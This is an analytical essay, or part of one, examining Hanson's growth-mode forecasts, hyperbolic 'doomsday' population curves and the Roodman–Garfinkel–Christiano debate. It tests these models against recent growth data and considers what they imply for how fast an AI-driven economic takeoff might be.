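To predict the next mode, Hanson assumes that its speed-up and total growth come from the same distributions as those of past modes, so the past values are samples of what could come next. Industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing this by the three past speed-up factors gives possible doubling times for the next mode of about 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubles every two weeks grows about 70 million-fold in a year.

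In Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers this a reasonable best guess if the modes follow a regular pattern, but he doesn't see a very strong reason to think they do.

The narrow range also depends on the model used. In the sum of four exponentials, the 58-year term splits the rise from farming to industry into two smaller steps, so the past speed-ups range from about 4 to about 270 times. The same method then gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. A doubling time of 4 years would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. So two models that fit the past almost equally well give forecasts that differ by a factor of up to 160.

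The dates vary even more. Hanson asks when industry will have produced as much growth as an earlier mode did, and the answer changes with the mode he chooses and how he counts growth.

| Model and method of counting | Dates from earlier economic modes | Date from brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Four exponentials, growth in world product | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, growth in world product | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
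| CES, growth of the industrial term after 2020 | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

The dates in the bottom row follow from the number of doublings in earlier modes. At 6.3 years per doubling, farming's 7.6 doublings take 48 years and hunting's 8.9 take 56, and Hanson counts both periods from 2020. Three of the dates had already passed when he wrote. He explains this by saying that industry had already added more doublings than hunting or farming did, even though by one definition it had not fully arrived. This could mean that the next mode is overdue, as Hanson later said, or that modes don't last for a fixed number of doublings. With only two completed economic modes as evidence, the second reading seems at least as good.

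In the 2004 essay, Hanson imagines a switch as gradual as the one to industry. The world economy grows by 6% in both 2039 and 2040, and the growth rate rises in 2041 by no more than an ordinary fluctuation. Growth is then 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. Finney asked how this fitted with another essay, in which Hanson concludes that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer.

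If the new mode doubles the economy every two weeks, there is no reason to expect to see its beginnings decades in advance. A sector that starts at a billionth of the economy and doubles every two weeks overtakes everything else in about 60 weeks. Hanson points to computer hardware as a possible beginning, but it had doubled every one to two years for decades, which is at least 25 times too slow. The lack of a faster-growing candidate is only a weak objection, given how quickly one could grow.

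### How the forecast changed between versions

Hanson added the short doubling times to the paper in revision. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) forecast that a new doubling time of between one month and four years would arrive within about 50 years. By 22 March 2000, when *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000) announced a revision, the estimate had fallen to weeks. The revised paper claimed a speed-up of more than a hundredfold only for the last two modes. The tables that Finney copied from it show an early human mode doubling every 1.37 million years and a later one doubling every 130,000 years, so the first speed-up was about tenfold.

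Three weeks later, Hanson (2000) announced a further revision that replaced two prehistoric population figures and added a series on animal brains as the earliest mode. The speed-ups between modes changed from about 10, 145 and 145 to about 150, 250 and 145, so each mode was now more than a hundred times faster than the last. There was good reason to change the data, since genetic evidence is better than old guesses, but the regularity that the forecast relies on is partly a product of those changes.

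Hanson's wording also became more cautious. In April he wrote that a new mode was "likely" within the next century, if modes are comparable. In the abstract of the later version from 2000, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" one. By then he had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from weeks to days.

In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson drops the 6.3-year figure and says that world output now doubles about every 15 years. That makes industry only about 60 times faster than farming, so past speed-ups range from 60 to 250 times. He concludes that the economy would soon double in a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives 22 days to three months. His range fits the old 6.3-year figure much better, which gives 9 to 38 days. His date for the next switch has a similar problem. He counts 10 industrial doublings so far and expects the 16th, which would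 match brain growth, by around 2075. At 15 years each, six more doublings would take until almost 2100.

### Does brain size belong in the series?

The first half-billion years of Hanson's table predate any economy, so the entry for that period combines two trends in the fossil record. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain volume divided by the 2/3 power of body volume doubled about every 50 million years. Multiplying the first rate by 2/3 and adding the second gives 0.0295 doublings per million years, or one every 34 million years.

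Hanson admits that brain size does not translate very directly into world product. He includes it because an economy of human-like creatures had to wait for a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain, so brain growth seems to him the relevant process before people began to spread. But that makes larger brains a precondition for the hunting economy, as oxygen in the air was, rather than an earlier and slower version of it.

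The brain-size series also tracks a maximum, while world product is a total. Hanson notes in the 2004 essay that the typical animal stayed about the same size while the range of sizes widened. The economic equivalent would be the wealth of the richest household, which can double while total output stays the same. The 150-fold speed-up from brains to hunters also compares the growth of an organ's volume with the growth of a population.

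Leaving out brains hardly changes the predicted speed, because the two economic speed-ups alone still give 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. But it leaves only two cases to support the claim of a regular pattern. It also removes the latest date from each row of the forecast table, including the only future date in the row for growth in world product under the CES model.

### Testing the model

Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next hundred years. World product actually grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The sum of four exponentials forecast 35-fold growth. The CES model, which he prefers, forecast only 22-fold, mainly because it put the industrial crossover at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3. Hanson concludes that the model is less reliable about timing than about growth rates.

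The test is not fully blind. Hanson hid the twentieth-century data from the fitting procedure, but he knew how the century had gone when he chose which formulas to fit.

A blinder test is possible now, because a quarter of a century has passed since the paper. At the 2020 crossover, farming and industry have equal weight in the CES formula. Farming's own growth rate is close to zero, so the economy should grow at about half of industry's rate, and half of ln 2 / 6.3 is about 5.5% a year. Before and after that date, the formula gives the following rates:

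| Year | Growth implied by the CES model |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 2.5% |
| 1950 | 3.7% |
| 2000 | 5.0% |
| 2020 | 5.5% |
| 2026 | 5.7% |

Actual growth is well below this. The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s October outlook puts it at 3.5% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projected 3.4% for 2027. Under the formula, growth should also rise every decade, but the World Bank expects the 2020s to be the weakest decade for global growth since the 1960s, according to Freight News' *Global economy to grow 2.6% in 2026*. Hanson himself noted in the 2008 article that growth was relatively steady from 1950 to 2003, a period in which the formula has it rising from 3.7% to 5.1%.

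Part of the gap arises because De Long multiplied growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for better products. That adjustment alarmed Finney, and the IMF makes no such allowance. Spread evenly over two centuries, the factor adds about 0.7 percentage points a year. Adding this to the recent figures would raise them to around 4%, which is well below 5.7% but fairly close to the 4.6% implied by the sum of four exponentials. The sum of exponentials, which Hanson liked less, has therefore done better in both tests.

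Hanson replies to doubts like Finney's that the world is in the middle of a long, slow transition, so we should not expect 6.3-year doublings yet. That explains why growth is below 11%, the full industrial rate, but not why it is below 5.5%, because the formula already allows for the slowness. The crossover could still be moved, since the fit to 1900 put it 40 years later. But bringing the formula down to 3.5% in 2025 with everything else unchanged would require moving the crossover to about 2104, or to the late 2070s even with the allowance for better products.

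A shortfall in industrial growth changes the forecast but doesn't rule out a faster mode. If the industrial economy actually doubles every 20 years (3.5% annual growth), it grew only about 45 times faster than the farming economy. The same method then gives the next mode a doubling time of between four weeks and five months. That would still be far faster than anything in history, but the range is too wide to fit Hanson's description of the original estimate as "remarkably precise".

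In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says his model implies that within a century or so the economy should switch, over about five years, to doubling every month or faster. A reader objected that this is not much of a prediction, because if growth took off in 2130, most people who had heard the prediction would be dead.

In the same post, Hanson says that growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. He cites two finds in support: stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they don't measure growth rates. They also fit poorly with the paper's value of a = 2.4,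 which implies that most of the switch to farming took about 2,400 years.

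## Separate growth modes or one continuous acceleration

Hanson divides long-run economic growth into separate modes. Others think growth accelerated more or less continuously for thousands of years, because more people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and more output fed more people. On this view, the farming and industrial eras are parts of a single curve, and the exception is the last half-century, when the acceleration stopped. Both sides use nearly the same data, most of which is poor.

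### How growth can feed on itself

The loop depends on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of most goods. Farmers who have to take turns with a plough can all use the idea of a plough at the same time. A larger population can therefore produce more ideas without each person getting a smaller share of them.

David Roodman's 2020 study for Open Philanthropy uses a toy economy to show how reinvestment in technology can make the growth rate rise. The economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment raises every input to two units. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. Reinvesting that larger output raises each input from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. If technology stays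 at one unit, output instead goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

The usual model squeezes all this into one quantity, y, which can stand for population or world product:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here s is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B, so B sets how strongly growth depends on size. Exponential growth is the case B = 0, and the hyperbolic economy of the first section is the case B = 1. For any B above 0, integrating gives y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt, where y₀ is the starting value. If g₀ is the starting growth rate, this becomes:

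y(t) = y₀ / (1 − B·g₀·t)^(1/B)

The expression in brackets falls to zero after 1/(B·g₀) years, and y is then infinite. With a starting growth rate of 1% a year, the results are:

| B | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 years | 69 years | 69 years | Never |
| 0.1 | 67 years | 62 years | 36 years | 1,000 years |
| 0.55 | 58 years | 39 years | 1.9 years | 182 years |
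| 1 | 50 years | 25 years | 5 weeks | 100 years |

Each doubling of y multiplies its growth rate by 2^B, so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took (93% for B = 0.1). Infinitely many intervals that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total, so y reaches infinity in finite time for any positive B, though a smaller B makes it take longer. With τ years left before that point, y grows at a yearly rate of 1/(B·τ).

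### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that crowding makes most species compete, which slows their growth. But people can communicate, so they can form coalitions against nature, and a larger coalition might do better. Their fit was:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

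N is the population in year t. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of about 1.01, and the typical error was 7%. The formula reaches infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. Gibbs (2026) writes in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The paper also checks how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date with the same formula and the evidence of their time. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Run backwards, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

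The date has passed. The table compares the formula with world population figures from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) and, for 2023, from the World Bank.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
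| 2023 | about 50 | 8.1 |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993. The growth rate had left the curve well before that, peaking at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Roodman, and falling by half by 2020. The formula gave only 1.7% for 1968, so population was running ahead of the curve, and the slowdown did not bring it below until the 1990s. After that the gap widened quickly. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that by the end of 2025 the formula had population doubling every six months.

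Population stopped following the curve because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility that the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for. For most of history, extra output led to more people, and living standards hardly changed. In the last century or so, most of the world has had smaller families and higher living standards instead. Ideas still raised output, but output no longer raised population, which broke the loop. Growth in world product has slowed less than population growth, partly because China and other poor countries have been catching up with rich ones.

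The 1960 paper called for limiting births through a "peoplo-stat", some mechanism that would cut the average family to just above two children. Rocha, who talked with von Foerster about the paper, reads it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that past data are a bad guide to systems that regulate themselves. Later writers have nonetheless kept fitting the curve in earnest.

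### Later fits

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer combined the population curve with an economic theory of how technology grows. He found that the population growth rate had been roughly proportional to population, so the exponent B was about 1. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports much the same pattern in De Long's estimates of world product.

Johansen and Sornette used United Nations population figures and De Long's output series, which they got from Hanson. They concluded that both population and output were on course to reach infinity in 2052, give or take ten years. The date is less certain than that range suggests. When they fixed it in advance at 2030, 2040 or 2050, all three curves captured the acceleration in population. When they estimated the date by fitting a simple curve, they got 2078. To narrow the range, they added oscillations that speed up as the date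 approaches, which gave the curve more freedom to follow bumps in the data. They interpreted the infinity as a sign of a coming change of regime rather than a literal forecast, and thought the change had probably begun when population growth peaked around 1970.

Roodman studied world product from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimated B at about 0.55. Unlike the earlier fits, his model includes random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry forward into later growth. In simulations that start in 10,000 BC, the median date at which output explodes is 1527. Output explodes by 3000 BC in one simulation and still hasn't exploded by AD 5000 in others. In simulations that start from actual output in 2019, the median explosion date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

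Roodman then tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and checking how surprising the next value was. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though by then the model had been fitted to data from the early industrial era. All four values since 1990 were low. So growth in the nineteenth century was faster than a continuous acceleration would suggest, and growth in recent decades has been slower. Without the random shocks, a B of 0.55 and infinite output in 2047 imply growth of nearly 9% in 2026, almost three times the 3.1% that the IMF expects.

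In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) refits the population curve with data up to 2023. He plots one divided by population, because this turns a hyperbola with B = 1 into a straight line that falls to zero. The plot is nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000, and extending that line gives zero, meaning infinite population, in 2030, close to von Foerster's date. But the line doesn't fit earlier data. Between 10,000 and 3000 BC, population grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then accelerated gently, on a path that would have produced only 0.8 billion people today and reached infinity in 3130. Around 1693, the number of people added each year jumped to about four times what that path implied, which Yakovenko attributes to industry and fossil fuels.

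His fit therefore partly supports both views. Growth accelerated within each of the later periods, but a single curve can't fit both, and the break comes roughly where Hanson puts one.

Yakovenko's forecast is weaker than his account of the past. He replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, whereas the United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. The fall is steep because the function he chose is nearly symmetrical around its peak, so population has to go down about as fast as it went up. His peak is also only 2% above the 2023 figure, a gap that growth of 1% a year would close in about two years.

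### Where the ancient figures come from

Ancient China and Rome held censuses, but for most places and dates nobody counted the population. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population history many of these studies rely on, defended their early figures by writing, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel tried to trace Kremer's numbers. As far as he could tell, all the figures for dates between 10,000 and 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane considers many published figures for past populations little better than guesses.

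Figures for later periods are also uncertain. Garfinkel describes those for most of the world between 1500 and 1800 as "guesstimates", and notes that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15%.

World product is harder to estimate than population because it also requires income per person. Before 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, so growth in output was mostly growth in population. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people at $400 each, or $1.6 billion. This method is sensible, but it makes the early output figures largely the population figures multiplied by a constant, so fitting a curve to both doesn't provide two separate tests of it.

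The guesses may also be based on assumptions about how populations grew. Paul Christiano notes in the comments under Garfinkel's post that historians' models of population often inform the numbers. If a historian assumes smooth growth to fill a thousand-year gap, anyone who later fits a curve to those numbers will find smooth growth.

Whether growth seems to have accelerated before industrialisation can depend on a single doubtful population estimate. Suppose there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 300 million at the time of Christ and 600 million in 1600, which is close to the figures in Roodman and in Johansen and Sornette. Population then doubled about every 1,600 years both before and after Christ, so growth did not accelerate. If the middle figure should be 150 million, the doubling time fell from about 1,900 years to 800, so the growth rate more than doubled. Christiano favours continuous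 acceleration, but he finds it very plausible that the middle figure is wrong by a factor of two or more, and agrees that an error of this size would rule out any conclusion about growth rates in the period.

### Garfinkel's case for distinct shifts

Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, and found very little support for it. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but almost nothing suggests that this continued an older trend, and a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well as a continuous acceleration does.

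Part of the case is statistical. Garfinkel fitted the same type of growth equation to population estimates up to 1700 and estimated B at between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes exponential growth (B = 0), while Kremer's value of 1 is well outside it. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 is just outside, but it is based on output rather than population and includes the industrial era. Garfinkel puts little weight on the result because the data are bad, and careful regression can't correct for that.

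Garfinkel also looked at archaeological studies that use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains to track population. Several show a burst of growth within a particular millennium, which researchers usually connect with the start of intensive farming in the region. This looks more like a series of local revolutions than a slow worldwide acceleration. But he thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that such data can't distinguish the two at all. Christiano also suspects that the argument is circular, because people in most of these regions were already farming, and researchers may date "intensive" farming by the growth it supposedly caused.

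The rest of the case is about causes. Garfinkel argues that growth worked differently in each era:

- Among foragers, much of it may have come from human evolution, and people who kept moving could not accumulate much capital.
- Farming societies grew by clearing land, spreading better crops and animals, and improving their methods through practice.
- Industrial societies have fossil fuels, mass education and organized research.

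Some of the speed-up before industrialization may also have been an accident. After 1500, potatoes and maize spread from the Americas and let the rest of the world feed more people, a gain that could happen only once.

Garfinkel discusses the economic historian Robert Allen's explanation of the industrial revolution, which shows how a shift in growth might start without a long acceleration first. In Allen's account, expanding trade made English wages unusually high and coal was unusually cheap, so it was profitable to invent labour-saving machines in England when it would not have been in a country with cheap workers. Growth that had depended on trade could then continue through invention, and it spread to other countries.

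Christiano answers that a long list of differences counts against a sudden break. If seven things drive growth and each changes at its own time, growth speeds up smoothly. A sudden break requires some reason for them all to change together. Garfinkel replies that the drivers seem to have changed within the same few centuries, perhaps because one set off another, though he admits such stories never fully satisfy him.

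Christiano also points out that a series of three exponentials fits the data after 1500 very poorly, even though it has more adjustable parameters than a single accelerating curve and so should fit better. It fits poorly because growth rose gradually for centuries, and this is the period with the best data. Garfinkel doesn't think this settles much, because a few centuries of messy change from one kind of economy to another needn't look like one exponential taking over from the next.

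Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the period before 1500, because the data can't show that growth was accelerating, though they can't show that it was steady either. For the industrial revolution, the best evidence of a break comes from attempts to fit hyperbolas. Roodman's model underestimated growth in the nineteenth century, and Yakovenko needed a second curve after 1700. Neither result supports the claim that the growth rate was constant within each era.

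### How much depends on the answer

Roodman's main reply is that Garfinkel tests the wrong value of B. Kremer claimed that B equals 1, and rejecting that claim leaves open whether B is above 0. If it is, growth still accelerates towards infinity, only later. Garfinkel's own range for B doesn't exclude this, since most of it lies above 0. But it doesn't exclude plain exponential growth either, so Roodman's reply shows only that the test doesn't rule out acceleration.

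Roodman also objects that nobody can say which curve fits better without stating what the errors should look like, because any curve fits if the errors can be anything. A good model's errors should look random, without long runs on the same side of the curve. Kremer checked for this, and Roodman's percentile test does something similar. Roodman's own model fails this check, with three high values in a row in the nineteenth century and four low ones since 1990. He accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that all those episodes are over.

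If more growth modes are still to come, growth in separate modes may have much the same result as continuous acceleration. Hanson's pattern implies that the economy would double about every two weeks in the next mode. Roodman notes that the mode after that could arrive within days and double the economy every few seconds, so growth through a sequence of modes also heads towards infinity.

Karnofsky, in Cold Takes, thinks the past data are a reasonable but ambiguous fit to continuous acceleration. If they turned out not to fit, he would lose Roodman's projection, but he thinks a replacement based on growth modes would still give a good chance of explosive growth this century. The theoretical argument that AI could speed up growth doesn't rest on ancient population figures, so it would still stand, though with less support from history. He would also still reject the view that forecasts of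 transformative AI need extraordinary evidence because they break a pattern of constant growth, since long-run growth has not been constant under either continuous acceleration or separate growth modes.

That last point is the most secure of the three because it depends only on growth having sped up around the industrial revolution, which nobody in the debate disputes. The replacement projection is much less secure because it assumes that the series of growth modes will continue. If industry was a one-off change, there may be no next growth mode.

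### What each reading implies for AI

On the continuous-acceleration view, growth has slowed since about 1970 because rising incomes stopped leading people to have more children. Extra output therefore no longer produced more people to have ideas. Tractors and looms could replace workers, but they couldn't invent anything. AI that does research would restore the feedback from output to ideas, because output would pay for computers, which would produce ideas that raise output. Roodman calls AI the most plausible channel for another economic explosion.

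Growth would not necessarily return to the old curve. Roodman's date of 2047 comes from a feedback loop that ran through human births and took a generation to turn extra food into extra adults. A loop that runs through computers would have its own values of s and B, which can't be estimated from ancient population figures. On this reading, history gives a reason to expect acceleration if AI can replace researchers, but very little information about when that will happen or how fast growth would become.

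If growth came in modes, AI could start another one, and Hanson's speed-up factors give a rough idea of how fast growth would then be. But nobody has a good theory of why modes begin, and the historical record gives no particular reason to think that the next one would come from AI or begin this century. If Garfinkel's one-off change is the right description, the past gives little reason to expect another acceleration, and the case for one has to rest on what AI can do.

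The continuous reading also makes a gradual start more likely. Christiano imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. When it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to yearly growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. That would be enormous by past standards, but people would see it coming. Christiano thinks it is unlikely to produce a fast takeoff by his definition.

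Christiano draws a modest conclusion from the long-run record. He treats acceleration as a random event that has some chance of happening each time output doubles, and he thinks that chance is somewhat lower now, after decades of stagnation. At present rates output doubles about every twenty years, so the next half-century would bring two or three doublings. On whether growth will take off soon, he says "maybe, maybe not", but he considers even that a large change from assuming that the future will look like the recent past.

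## How sudden past transitions were

If the next growth mode resembles the earlier ones, people will want to know how long they have between the first signs and the full effect. Speed-up factors don't measure this, because an economy could speed up a hundredfold over five centuries or five weeks. How much warning people get also depends on whether anyone is measuring the change, since they can miss even a slow one if nobody is.

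Hanson's three speed-up factors all lie between about 145 and 250, but his transitions differ in how sudden they were. In his CES formula, most of the switch to farming took only 2.6 doublings at the farming rate, while most of the switch to industry takes about 67 doublings at the industrial rate. The exponent a differs accordingly, and Hanson calls the switch to farming sharp and the switch to industry smooth.

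### Farming

When wild wheat and barley ripen, their ears break apart and scatter the grain. Domesticated plants keep their grain until they are threshed, so archaeologists can track domestication by the share of ears that don't shatter. *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* reports larger grains at many southwest Asian sites from 9700–8700 BC, but non-shattering ears became dominant across the Fertile Crescent only between 7500 and 6300 BC. *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* gives 3,000 to 4,000 years for the whole process in wheat and barley, and some millennia for Chinese rice. If the change took 3,500 years at an even pace, the share of non-shattering plants rose by less than one percentage point in a 25-year generation, too little for any farmer to notice.

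This long timescale has critics. *When half is more than the whole* warns against reading the proportions of shattering and non-shattering ears too simply, and points out that people were already collecting cereals in large quantities 23,000 years ago. Some crops also changed faster. *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* finds that rye grains in Europe became 29% broader within 500 to 1,000 years, during the first millennium BC. This was long after farming began, so it is poor evidence of how quickly hunters became farmers.

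### Industry

The industrial revolution looks slower now than it once did, because in the 1980s the economic historian Nicholas Crafts sharply lowered the older estimates of early British growth. On his figures, output per person grew by only about half a percent a year between 1801 and 1831, decades after the first cotton mills opened. That adds up to about 5% in ten years, which a bad harvest could easily hide. Someone living in Manchester could see the factories, but there were no national accounts at the time, and even with them that person could not have seen a new growth mode.

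Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, and that this amount changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. That would spread the transition over three steps and about two and a half centuries. This reading is unusual because most growth theory assumes constant percentages.

The duration also depends on which country's economy one follows. Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that American output per person has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year. A leading country could therefore be most of the way through the switch while much of the world had hardly started.

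### Modern human behaviour

*Expanding the causal menu* recounts that most researchers long believed modern human culture appeared suddenly in Europe about 50,000 years ago. Such a sudden appearance would fit poorly with Hanson's account, which treats the whole hunting era as one mode with no revolution in the middle.

*Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort* describes the main rival accounts. The archaeologist Richard Klein still favours a sudden change, which he places in Africa 50,000 to 40,000 years ago and attributes to mutations affecting the brain. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argue for a gradual build-up in Africa that began 200,000 to 150,000 years ago. Nicholas Conard proposes several separate origins, each with its own pace.

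The evidence now leans towards a long build-up. People in Africa were making composite tools, using pigments and wearing shell beads well before 50,000 years ago. According to *Organization of residential space, site function variability, and seasonality of activities*, Neanderthals developed similar habits around the same time, which is hard to explain by a late mutation in our own species. However, *Karl Pribram, the James Arthur Lectures, and What Makes Us Human* objects that blades, pigment grinding and shellfishing are economic activities, which show complex but not symbolic thinking. On that view, symbolic thought still appeared suddenly.

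Hanson took the gradual account as support for his model. According to the *Science* report he quotes in the Overcoming Bias post, apparent revolutions may also reflect gaps in the record, or responses to changing conditions by people who had the necessary abilities all along. If so, his model faces one less anomaly. But the same caution applies to the switches Hanson wants to keep, particularly farming, where the record is also thin.

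### Complex cells

Researchers dispute both the order of the steps that led to complex cells and how long they took. Kay and colleagues estimate that the host's lineage split from its closest known relatives about 1.1 billion years before the last common ancestor of living complex cells, and that the mitochondrion's lineage split from its own closest known relatives about 600 million years before that ancestor. They date 85% of the gene duplications on the host's side to before the merger, and conclude that by then the host had an internal skeleton, internal membranes and the beginnings of a nucleus.

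*Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* supports this order using a different method. Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for the closest microbial relatives of genes that complex cells share. Asgard archaea, the group of microbes that the host came from, contributed to most of the cell's basic systems, while the mitochondrion's ancestors contributed mainly to energy production. This shows where the genes came from, but not when they arrived.

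The durations are much less certain. *ATP synthase evolution on a cross-braced dated tree of life* estimates gaps of only about 520 million years for the host and 440 million for the bacterium, with overlapping ranges. Both methods also measure from the split with the closest *known* relatives, so discovering a closer relative would shorten the estimated gap.

Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, suggests that the host changed in a fairly short burst. Unlike the bacterium, the host was not used to oxygen. Once inside, the bacterium would have produced reactive forms of oxygen that damaged the host's DNA, causing many mutations and strong selection for repairs. This burst could look like a very long period on a molecular clock, which infers time from accumulated genetic change. Speijer also asks why no complex cells survive from the long period before the merger, and notes that the Asgard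 archaea grown in laboratories have no visible internal compartments. He acknowledges that a large majority of researchers disagree with him.

"Abrupt" does not always refer to time in this literature. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2025) calls the change "abrupt and yet continuous". It compares average gene and protein lengths in 6,519 species. Average protein length increases with average gene length until genes reach about 1,500 DNA letters. Beyond that, average protein length stops increasing, and genes lengthen by adding stretches that don't code for protein. The break is sharp when protein length is plotted against gene length, but at the paper's estimated growth rate, average gene length takes about 95 million years to increase by a tenth.

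### Did each switch take less than one doubling?

In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson claims that each switch took much less time than one doubling under the previous mode, with the switch to farming taking a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries. Nobody can test this claim on complex cells, because the doubling time of earlier life is unknown. For farming and industry, the result depends on how one measures the switch. The last column of the table takes the length of each switch as a share of the previous doubling time and applies that share to the latest doubling of world product, which Roodman places between 2000 and 2019.

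| Switch and measure | Duration | Share of previous doubling | Same share of 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, CES formula | 2,400 years | 1% | 11 weeks |
| Farming, domestication of wheat and barley | 3,000–4,000 years | 1–2% | 3–4 months |
| Farming, Hanson's blog post | 95,000 years | 42% | 8 years |
| Industry, 1600 to 1900 | 300 years | 33% | 6 years |
| Industry, CES formula | 430 years | 47% | 9 years |

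The claim holds easily for farming on the first two measures. Whether domestication took 500 years or 10,000, that is a small fraction of the 224,000 years Hanson gives for a hunting-era doubling. The transition to industry took a third to a half of a doubling time, which is hardly "much less" than one.

The dates behind the third row, 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, make the two switches about equally smooth, but they conflict with the sharp farming transition in Hanson's paper. He therefore can't claim both a regular series of switch durations and that sharp transition.

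The claim would also hold almost automatically for any series with such large speed-up factors. If a new mode is 145 times faster than the old one, one old doubling lasts as long as 145 new ones. A switch could last 100 doublings at the new rate and still take less than one old doubling time.

### A new mode in the 2040s

Hanson illustrates the next switch with a mode that doubles the economy every 2.3 weeks and takes over as smoothly as industry did. He supposes that it first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value. If growth was 6% a year before, that makes it about 6.4%. Continuing from there with the CES formula gives the following path:

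| Year | Growth in world output |
|---|---|
| 2040 | about 6% |
| 2041 | 6.4% |
| 2042 | 7.6% |
| 2043 | 13% |
| 2044 | 40% |
| 2045 | 230% |
| 2046 | 50-fold |
| 2047 | 8,000-fold |

The new mode's influence multiplies by about 4.4 each year, so the extra growth is tiny at first and overwhelming soon afterwards. By 2047, Hanson writes, output would have grown by a larger factor than it had between two million BC and 2040. The path in the table reaches that point slightly later, in the first half of 2048. (The rates in his 2004 essay are similar until 2044 and lower after that.)

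How much warning this gives depends on what people would notice. Growth of 6.4% instead of 6% would look like an ordinary good year, and 7.6% might too. Growth of 13%, in 2043, would be an obvious change, and output would begin its first one-year doubling about a year later. An earlier draft, which Finney quoted, counted the mode as noticeable only once it raised the growth rate by 30%, and gave five years to the overwhelming stage instead of six.

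Hanson used the more gradual precedent. If the new mode replaced industry as suddenly as farming replaced hunting, the economy would take about seven weeks to go from the barely visible rise of 2041 to doubling every year. Most countries publish output figures quarterly, so this change could happen between two releases.

### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano (2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The definition doesn't specify how many years the whole change takes. The same pattern should hold at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, and so on. The slower doubling matters because it would give everyone time to see the change and respond, which affects whether one group could gain control.

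Continuous acceleration passes this test unless it is extremely steep. In the hyperbolic model with B = 1, the doubling time falls from four years to two and then to one. The model passes for any B up to 2. A sequence of growth modes can fail because the growth rate can jump more than fourfold within a single doubling.

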